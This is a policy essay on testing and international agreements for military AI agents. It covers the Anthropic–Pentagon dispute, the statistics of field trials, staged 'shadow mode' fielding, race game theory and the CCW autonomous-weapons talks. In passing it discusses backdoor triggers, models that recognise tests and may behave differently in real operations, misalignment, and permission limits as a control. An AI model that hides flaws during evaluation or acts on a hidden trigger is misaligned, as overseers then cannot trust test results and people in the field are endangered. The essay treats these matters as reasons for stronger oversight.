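The White House framework that accompanied NSM-25 allowed an agency's chief AI officer to serve as the independent reviewer of a new system. The same officer was responsible for promoting AI and removing barriers to its use, and could waive the safety practices. This was a weakness because even a conscientious official with those duties has mixed incentives.

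### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also act as a check by refusing to sell a model for uses it considers unsafe. In February 2026, while negotiating with the Department of Defense, Anthropic refused to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being free to use the model for all lawful purposes. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which, as Klare explains, essentially barred it from federal contracts. By May the department had agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks.

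Accounts differ on who was trying to change the terms. Klare writes that Anthropic tried to impose limits, while Liang and Nguyen write that the department tried to remove existing ones.

The government's main argument is that authority over the armed forces belongs to the president, whom voters elect, and the chain of command below the president, rather than to an unelected software company. A commander who depends on a model also needs to know that the supplier will not withdraw it during an operation. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

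Anthropic's position rests partly on how little the phrase "any lawful use" rules out. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main limit on them is a directive that the department can revise or waive. A supplier that accepts the phrase therefore accepts whatever limits its customer chooses. A developer may also know more than the customer about where its model fails. METR's review found that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment in its own models, which is a reason for the company to keep them out of weapons that fire without a person's approval.

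Federal courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a risk. In August a court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument about influence over the models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

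The argument about influence would make every supplier a risk, because every developer shapes its model through training. Anthropic differs mainly in having announced its limits. The government can answer that a company that has refused once is more likely to refuse again, but a company that keeps quiet about its objections would be harder to plan around. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen thinks Congress should decide where the limits lie, which seems the best answer to the question of authority because neither a supplier nor a defence secretary would then set the rules alone. Somebody would still have to establish whether a model is fit for a permitted use.

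### What a test can establish

Tests can measure how often an agent fails in conditions like those of the test. Suppose the navy wants to be 95 per cent confident that the strait agent misjudges fewer than one ship in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 independent trials in a row without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A simulator could run these in days, but at sea, with five realistic encounters a day, they would take 600 days.

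If the navy had only the 30 days in Hegseth's order, it could run 150 encounters at sea. Even if the agent made no mistakes in them, the navy could rule out, with the same confidence, only error rates above about 2 per cent. An agent that assesses 200 ships a day could pass that test and still make almost four mistakes a day.

Even 3,000 perfect trials would cover only the conditions that the testers thought of, and an enemy looks for others. The trials would also give no protection against an opponent who knows the trigger for a backdoor. Some models show signs of recognising tests, so good behaviour on a test range may not carry over to real operations.

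Updates are also hard to test. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to examine each new "operating state" of a weapon. If the ways it can move between states change, the whole system may need retesting. This suits a missile, because engineers can list its modes, such as searching, tracking and homing. An agent's state includes its memory and everything it has read during the task, so nobody can list every possible state. A new model may also differ from the old one in ways its developer did not intend. The navy can rerun its old tests on the new version, but those tests were designed to find the old version's faults and may miss new ones.

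Testing can show that an agent is bad, or that it is good enough for familiar, frequent tasks where mistakes do little harm. It cannot show that an agent will never do something disastrous in a situation nobody has tried, so for rare and irreversible failures the navy has to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

### Safeguards and their cost in speed

A realistic test range would help test how an agent handles unfamiliar conditions. NSPM-11 calls for such a range for national security uses of AI, subject to funding from Congress. In the navy's case, an opposing team would command real boats, forge transponder signals and plant false web pages, and could change tactics whenever the agent recognised them. Such exercises take months to organise. The team could save time by using a simulator to find promising attacks and the range to confirm them.

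Independent evaluators would reduce the temptation to pass a system because a deadline is near. They would need security clearances, access to the model and the power to delay fielding until they report. Few people have both the clearance and the expertise, and those at the NSA have a conflict of interest. The navy could instead pay an outside group to work in a classified facility and require it to report to Congress as well as to the programme's managers.

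Limited permissions work even if the tests have missed something. The navy could let the agent read databases but give it no technical means to launch a drone, so that a misaligned or compromised agent could at worst mislead the officer. The officer would then have to check each request. If the agent requests 40 flights a day and each request takes five minutes to check, the checks will take more than three hours a day. Permissions also need regular review, because several steps that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination.

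Staged fielding would let the navy learn from real traffic without trusting the agent at once. For the first two months, the agent could run in "shadow mode", receiving live data and recording what it would do, without its commands being carried out. Officers would make their own decisions and then compare them with the agent's. The agent would see fewer signs that it was being tested than in an artificial scenario, and the comparison would quickly expose an agent that treats every fishing boat as a threat. Shadow mode cannot show how another navy would react, because the agent has not yet acted. For the next two months, the agent could recommend actions. Only after that could it launch unarmed drones, subject to a veto.

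That schedule takes four months before the agent launches anything, compared with Hegseth's 30 days for a new model. The two are compatible if the 30 days apply to office work and reading tools, and the stages apply to anything that moves a ship or a weapon. The navy would often use a model one or two versions behind the newest and lose some capability as a result. A rival that skipped the stages would have the newer agent at sea first.

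## Why seek international agreement before deployment, and does the argument hold?

A navy that spends four months testing its agent has to worry that the navy across the strait won't. If both cut their tests short for that reason, each gets a less reliable agent and neither gets a lead. An agreement could let both of them take the four months. The case for making one early rests on four premises:

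1. An agent's failures can harm other states as well as the one that fielded it.
2. Each state tests too little because it fears falling behind.
3. An agreement can remove that fear.
4. States can set limits more easily before their forces depend on a system.

The case for international agreement before deployment depends on four claims. The first is that an agent's failures can harm others besides the state that fielded it. If they couldn't, that state could decide for itself how much risk to accept. The second is that rivalry cuts testing short. If it didn't, national rules such as Directive 3000.09 might be enough. The third is that an agreement would change what states do, and the fourth is that it would be harder to reach after deployment.

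### Harm that crosses borders

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may not protect even the country that adopts it, because AI accidents in other countries can still affect it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give a military example in which an AI weapon patrolling a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back, or advises its operators to. The soldiers on the other side would be harmed by a flaw in software that their own country had no chance to test.

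*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), makes the much larger claim that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority. This claim concerns AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, so it adds little to the case for testing an agent that tracks ships.

One objection is that ordinary weapons also go astray across borders, yet states generally manage without treaties on how to test missiles. A government whose missile hits a neighbour's ship has to answer for it, which already gives it a reason to be careful. There is also no public case of a military agent harming another state by pursuing the wrong goal. The closest cases are civilian. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) includes a July 2026 incident among recent loss-of-control incidents. It began during an OpenAI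 model evaluation, and OpenAI worked with another company, Hugging Face, to address it. The premise is convincing for agents that move ships, fire weapons or enter foreign networks, but weak for agents that draft travel forms.

### The fear of falling behind

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a simple mathematical model of how competitors race to the bottom on safety. In the model, "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety means slower development, and the winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster. Each competitor can improve its odds of winning by cutting safety a little, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

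The model includes a term for how much worse it is to lose than to win. If that term is zero, a competitor benefits as much from a rival's success as from its own and has no reason to cut safety. The incentive to race therefore depends on losing being worse than winning, and between armed forces that difference can be very large.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) write in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage. Hegseth's instruction to treat slowness as the greater risk fits that description. Ignorance can make the fear worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that policymakers who don't know what AI weapons can do may overestimate them to avoid investing too little.

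There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

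The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no significant difference, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but this result was weaker and depended on the statistical model.

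The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated. The players were also individuals with a little money at stake, not governments. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that states will slow down once they learn a system is dangerous.

War could add to the pressure, even if no great power is fighting. Kempkey and colleagues describe how such a war might loosen limits on AI. In their scenario, an army short of time accepts a less well-aligned system because a safer one would arrive later or do less. As the war drags on and the army loses experienced staff, it gives their jobs to AI, along with access to secret data and permission to issue commands. By then so much depends on the system that its faults are hard to notice and correct.

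They call this the most speculative part of their paper and also give the case against it. A failure in battle can be disastrous, so commanders may prefer a slower system that they know works. And if safer systems perform just as well, war would not push armies to give up safety for performance. Caution and haste could both occur in the same army, because soldiers who stand next to a weapon have more reason to distrust it than a headquarters that wants faster reports.

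This is part of a broader objection that states already have a self-interested reason to make their military systems reliable. An unreliable weapon can kill its own side, as Patriot batteries did in 2003, and the US Army trains its cyber agents in a sandbox even though no treaty requires it. Some gaps in testing also have little to do with rivals. For example, an international agreement would not fill the empty posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division. The strength of a state's self-interest in reliability depends on how much it expects to lose if its own systems fail.

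### When testing pays without a treaty

Suppose two rival states each choose between testing an agent first and fielding it now. If both test, each gets a benefit of 4. If only one fields now, it gets 5 − c, where c is the loss it expects from its own agent's failures, and the other gets 0. If both field now, neither has a lead and each gets 2 − c. The table compares one state's payoffs for each choice its rival could make.

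| Expected cost of own failures | If the rival tests | If the rival fields | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | Test 4, field 4.5 | Test 0, field 1.5 | Field, whatever the rival does |
| c = 1.5 | Test 4, field 3.5 | Test 0, field 0.5 | Do the same as the rival |
| c = 3 | Test 4, field 2 | Test 0, field −1 | Test, whatever the rival does |

When c is 0.5, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by fielding, so both field and get 1.5, although each would get 4 if both tested. A promise to test is not enough here, because each state gains 0.5 by breaking it.

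When c is 1.5, each state prefers to do what the other does, whether that is testing or fielding. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. Each state should test if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test. The two governments need to reassure each other, perhaps by announcing their test schedules and inviting observers, but they don't need penalties.

When c is 3, testing is in each state's own interest, so a treaty adds nothing. With these payoffs, the dilemma applies whenever c is below 1. Between 1 and 2, each state will test if it is assured that the other will too. Above 2, each state does better by testing, whatever the other does.

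*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats a contest over autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that accelerates alone gains a decisive edge in the air. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Military agents could fit either description. The payoffs in such games are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, so two experts may disagree about treaties because they assume different payoffs.

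*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which two companies continuously adjust their speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the danger is moderate, both racing and holding back can be stable, and greater danger favours holding back. Faster safety research also favours holding back, but racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as the maximum speed of development. If the same holds for states, better safety research would not end a race by itself.

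So far the game leaves out harm to the other state. Suppose that when a state fields its agent, it also lowers its rival's payoff by 2. With c at 0.5, both states get −0.5 if they both field, and a state that tests alone gets −2. Fielding is still better for each state by the same margin as before, because a state suffers from its rival's failures whether or not it tests its own agent. The harm raises the benefit of mutual testing from 2.5 to 4.5 per state but gives neither state a new reason to test alone. This is the best reply to the claim that self-interest is enough to make states test, since a self-interested state considers only the harm that failures do to itself.

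States also act on their estimate of the harm, c, which may be wrong. If both think c is 0.5 when it is really 3, both will field and lose 1 each. Sharing information about failures might then help more than a promise to test, because each state would see that it was hurting itself.

### Would rivals keep an agreement?

The most common objection is that rivals will cheat. In an assurance game they have little reason to, because a state that expects its rival to test gets 4 by testing and 3.5 by cheating. The objection is much stronger in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agreement has to penalise cheating by more than a state gains from it.

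Repetition can do this. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year with c at 0.5, and each would stop testing for good if the other cheated. A cheater gains 0.5 once and then loses 2.5 every year after that. A state does better by keeping the agreement as long as it values next year's benefits at least one-sixth as much as this year's. But repetition works only if the honest state can detect the cheating and one year's lead doesn't settle the contest.

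The history of arms control also suggests that fear of a response matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present and found that states have broken binding treaties and kept informal agreements. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind.

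The threat to retaliate in kind is weaker for untested software. A country attacked with gas can respond with gas, but a navy whose rival skips its tests can only skip its own, which hurts both. Scharre and Lamberth also expect AI to be hard to control because so many countries and companies have it. The game has only two players, but a real agreement might need a dozen, each worried about all the others.

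Hendrycks and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less trust. States would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project aimed at dominance, using cyber attacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They argue that something like this deterrence already exists and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat is meant for a few enormous projects, and no government would plausibly strike a data centre because a rival had cut short the trials of a ship-tracking agent. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard AI weapons as increasingly essential to military strength, so they would not want a general delay in deployment.

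### Blinding lasers and landmines

Scharre and Lamberth give reasons why limits on a weapon may be easier or harder to agree before it enters service. At that stage, no force depends on the weapon and no office within the military has an interest in defending it. But states may refuse to give up something whose value they don't yet know, and they often guess wrong about how it will develop. In 1899, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas but not gas released from canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War.

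The ban on blinding lasers is the best-known example of a successful early ban. Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for it in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The United States initially opposed a ban but later supported one. In October 1995, states adopted the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

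The ban on permanently blinding lasers came before their use in armed conflict could spread. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) states that some variants had already been on the battlefield, but *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) reports that no state had ever used one in armed conflict.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* treats the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a model for banning autonomous weapons. One argument that persuaded armed forces at the time applies well to software. A blinding laser would have cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so experts expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, and those countries could see that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. A stolen or published AI model could spread far faster. Human Rights Watch overstates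 the protocol's success when it says nobody ever produced the weapons, since China reportedly built about 22 lasers meant mainly to blind people before stopping in 2000.

In other respects lasers and software have little in common. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep laser rangefinders and "dazzlers", which blind people only for a moment. Crootof lists twelve conditions that favour a successful ban, such as the weapon being ineffective, easy to replace or not yet in service. She found that only one, public campaigning, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons can react faster than any person, and armies have no substitute for them comparable to the dazzlers they could use instead of blinding lasers.

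Rosert and Sauer also argue that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon. It causes no characteristic injury, and an autonomous drone may look just like one that a pilot flies by radio.

These are strong arguments against using lasers as a precedent for a ban, but weaker ones against a duty to test. A state that agrees to test an agent before deploying it loses some time but keeps the agent. Crootof herself thinks states may regulate weapons they will not ban, as they did with nuclear weapons. Rosert and Sauer likewise recommend a duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban.

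States can also agree to ban a weapon after it is in wide use, as they did with anti-personnel mines. Armies had used mines since the nineteenth century, and most officers considered them legal and useful. In the 1990s, campaigners documented the civilians whom mines had killed or maimed, and questioned the weapon's military value in published studies. After CCW members failed to agree on a full ban, Canada led separate negotiations in which a two-thirds majority could decide. States signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997, fourteen months after those talks began. Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that the treaty had almost completely stopped the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines.

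That success came after a great many deaths, and the treaty did not bind every country. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that neither Russia nor the United States has joined. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted 166 countries in the treaty on 1 December 2025, but five of them were already withdrawing. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, which expected Finland and Poland to follow in January and February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

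All five border Russia, and Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that they cited the increased military danger from it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, and lists new use and production among the causes.

The two cases give only modest support to the claim about timing. States banned blinding lasers early, but they gave up very little by doing so. They banned landmines late and kept to the ban for a quarter of a century, until some of them felt threatened by a neighbour that had never joined. A weapon's military value and whether the most dangerous rival accepts the same limit seem to have mattered at least as much as when the ban was agreed.

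Military AI resembles landmines more than blinding laser weapons, because armed forces already use and value it. But an army can restrict an AI agent's permissions in an afternoon, much faster than it can recover mines it has buried. Limits on software are therefore easy to accept, even after deployment, but just as easy to abandon in a crisis.

Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans last longer than rules about how to use a weapon. Between the world wars, states tried to restrict submarines and aerial bombing without banning them, and the restrictions collapsed once fighting began. Complicated rules have worked best in peacetime and between few parties, as in the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. A duty to test is a complicated rule, but armies would do much of the testing in peacetime.

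### What a delay costs

Delaying deployment for testing can also harm people if the new system is better than the one it replaces. According to Rosert and Sauer's summary, supporters of autonomous weapons expect greater precision, lower costs and faster reactions. Supporters also point out that an autonomous weapon can keep working without a radio link to its operator.

Suppose an army wrongly strikes ten civilian sites a month. A new agent would cut that to six if it works but raise it to 25 if it has a hidden flaw. The army can keep its old methods for four months while it tests the agent, and then field it only if it works. If the agent is sound, testing it first leads to 16 more wrongful strikes than fielding it immediately. If the agent is flawed and the army fields it untested without noticing the flaw for a year, it makes 180 more wrongful strikes than it would have with its old methods.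 Over the year, testing leads to fewer wrongful strikes on average if the chance of a flaw is above about 8 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on how soon the army would notice the flaw in service. If it noticed after one month and went back to its old methods, testing would be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were above about 50 per cent. Close monitoring can therefore replace some testing when mistakes are frequent, visible and limited, but it can't do so for a failure that might start a war, because the army would learn of the flaw too late.

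Delay can also weaken deterrence. Finland and the Baltic states did not want to go without mines that Russia was free to lay, and a country in the same position would be reluctant to spend four months testing an agent that its neighbour had already fielded. A country under attack would have even more reason to refuse the delay. An agreement could allow shorter trials in wartime, but the history of submarines and bombers suggests that states would stretch such an exception.

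### What "before deployment" can still mean

Some critics think the proposal comes too early. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help build arms control, but they concede that the time for it may not have come yet, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They also point out that private companies lead its development and that the technology can change faster than diplomats negotiate. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or exchanges of information, which reduce mistrust without limiting weapons.

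Others could reasonably say that it comes too late. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with publicly documented unmanned or AI capabilities. By 2024, armed forces had deployed 14 of them, which came from seven countries, including Russia, Iran and Turkey. Not all of them choose their own targets, and the list predates the agents of 2026, but an agreement can no longer come before any military AI is deployed.

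"Before deployment" can therefore only mean before each new and riskier use. In the strait, both navies may already use agents to search databases, and neither would give that up. An agreement could still require tests before an agent may send a drone towards the other navy's ships without an officer's order, again before it controls an armed vessel, and again when a new model replaces the one that passed. The case for agreement is strongest at steps like these, because a failure could hurt the other side and neither navy yet depends on the new permission.

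A weakness of this approach is that a navy could expand an agent's authority in steps so small that none seems to need a test. Once officers relied on one step, the next would look like a minor improvement. The agreement would therefore need thresholds that both sides understand in the same way, such as "the agent may launch a drone without an order". A threshold such as "a significant increase in autonomy" would leave each navy to decide when a test was required.

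## What have states agreed so far?

No international agreement yet sets such a threshold. The one binding duty before deployment is the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which does not prescribe any tests. All agreements between states specifically on military AI are voluntary. States have worked longest on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they gave experts two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

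| Commitment | Who joined | What it covers | Binding? | Anything before deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) | More than 170 states, including Russia and China but not the United States | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Yes | A legal review |
| CCW mandate (November 2026) | All 128 parties, by consensus | Autonomous weapons | Undecided | Not yet |
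| General Assembly committee vote on autonomous weapons (October 2026) | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | A call for negotiations | No | No |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI (December 2024) | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | Military AI in general | No | No |
| REAIM summit declaration, A Coruña (February 2026) | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China | Military AI in general | No | Encourages risk assessment and testing |
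| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | 58 countries by late 2024, without China or Russia | Military AI, including decision support | No | Legal reviews and testing |
| US-China statement (November 2024) | The United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | AI safety and security | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

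### How the CCW reached a draft

The CCW's members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Experts met informally for three years before the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any of them could join. By 2019 the group had produced 11 guiding principles. Its 2023 mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty could therefore work on the same text as governments that opposed one, without either side conceding anything about the text's legal force.

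Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group from 2024, combined governments' proposals into a draft known as the rolling text. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings discussing it over three years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* says that 42 states announced in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on this draft.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand or its use kills nobody.

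The draft has two tiers. The first would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, including those whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Such weapons are already unlawful, so this tier mostly restates existing duties. The second would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all other autonomous weapons. Commanders could provide it by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by making sure they can deactivate the weapon in time. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's involvement. This last measure matters most for AI agents, because they can revise their goals as they work.

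One part of the draft sets out what states should do "prior to potential deployment". They should review whether each weapon is lawful, and review it again after changes that significantly affect how it finds or attacks targets. They should also test it, including in realistic simulations of its use, train its operators, and take steps against automation bias. This is close to what supporters of agreement before deployment want. But the draft only says states "should" do these things, and it does not specify what result a weapon must achieve in its tests or who would check.

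### What the experts cut

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, after removing a good deal of text. In den Bosch explained some of the changes on 3 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had deleted a paragraph that Austria noted was about manufacturing. The December draft had told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had.

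The December draft had asked states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon understand its capabilities and limits. Understanding is difficult to guarantee, so he also changed this provision to ask only that these people be able to understand them. A state might therefore comply by providing a clear manual, even if nobody reads it.

Switzerland warned the same day that the text was already the minimum needed to move forward, and that further deletions could jeopardise the whole package. More deletions followed. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. The final version omits earlier references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

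The following week, France listed other elements missing from the report, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters, legal reviews of modified weapons, and the technical details of testing. These omissions removed much of what would have applied to software that makes its own plans and changes with every update.

Even so, the group had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, after failing to do so for years. It had also agreed that control and human judgement are necessary for complying with the law. The United States praised both results. Austria found the outcome well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it called the common ground "no minor feat".

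### What governments want

At a preparatory meeting in the second week of September, governments said what they wanted from the November Review Conference, where the CCW's members would decide what to do next. The United Nations' machine-generated transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, contains many of their statements.

Russia argued that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and saw no convincing case for new limits. It expected autonomous weapons to have large advantages under humanitarian law and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. It also insisted that the CCW was the best place for these talks and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

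The United States wanted experts to keep working out how existing law applies, over several years and with subgroups for legal and technical questions. It suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice, which would also build confidence between them. It has a fair point that the details need more work, because the group never settled when a modified weapon needs a new review. Austria replied in effect that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the issues left open in the group's last week.

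China's position is less clear. It welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a mandate that every member could accept. In a 2022 working paper, it had proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five characteristics, and the ban would apparently not cover a weapon that humans could stop.

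Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. They and their supporters argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, in den Bosch said that some states want new rules to close gaps in accountability, since the law binds people and states, not machines.

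Both sides accept that humanitarian law applies, but they disagree about whether its general duties are precise enough. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, but no existing rule specifies how long an autonomous weapon may search for targets or over how wide an area. Russia would leave those limits to each government. A treaty could set common limits, which would also let a rival know what to expect from the weapon.

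Several governments stood between these camps. France could accept a mandate to negotiate but was willing to compromise. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate. Like India and South Korea, it opposed moving the work outside the CCW, because separate talks could produce competing sets of rules and the major military powers might not take part.

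### The Seventh Review Conference

In October 2026 the seven leading supporters proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) expected fierce opposition from the United States and Russia.

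The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest public account of what followed. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told him in the corridors.

A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", but very few seemed to know what the term meant. As the night went on, supporters of a treaty offered a plain protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

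The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

These changes affect what the experts can propose. A protocol is a binding addition to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers, while an instrument could be a set of guidelines. The group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend which form it should take. Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 parties can block the wording during drafting or a binding form at the end.

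Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. They pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had judged the draft elements a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty. In November the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

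Campaigners criticised the outcome more harshly. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots coalition, said the delay put civilians at risk while armed forces were already using the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, called the outcome an "empty agreement". Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

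Thöni has a point, because the group must now write an instrument, whereas before it had to list what one might contain. But treaty supporters made nearly all the concessions, and the new mandate gives Russia and the United States no new reason to accept binding rules in 2028. A majority of states could negotiate separately, as Canada and its partners did on landmines. They could probably write stronger rules that way, but some of the countries whose weapons worry them most would stay out.

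### How much support is there?

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a single government cannot block it, but its resolutions do not bind states. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions passed by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024, 156 to 5 in 2025 and 163 to 5 in October 2026. Overall support has hardly changed, but the United States, which supported the 2023 resolution, opposed those of 2025 and 2026. Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel also voted against the 2026 resolution.

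These figures overstate support for a treaty. The 2026 resolution asked the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that favoured negotiations on binding rules. Seventy of them were CCW parties, about 55 per cent of the total. Stop Killer Robots published a higher count during the Review Conference, headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Even the lowest of these counts would be enough to start negotiations in a forum that decides by majority.

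Løvold also cites a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, co-published the poll. The figure also does not measure how many people would accept a treaty that their country's rivals refused to join.

In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI beyond weapons, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, and Russia and North Korea voted against. The resolution affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. It is broad enough to cover an agent that ranks targets or plans a campaign, but it sets no conditions for using one.

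### Summits and political declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China joined a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China both declined.

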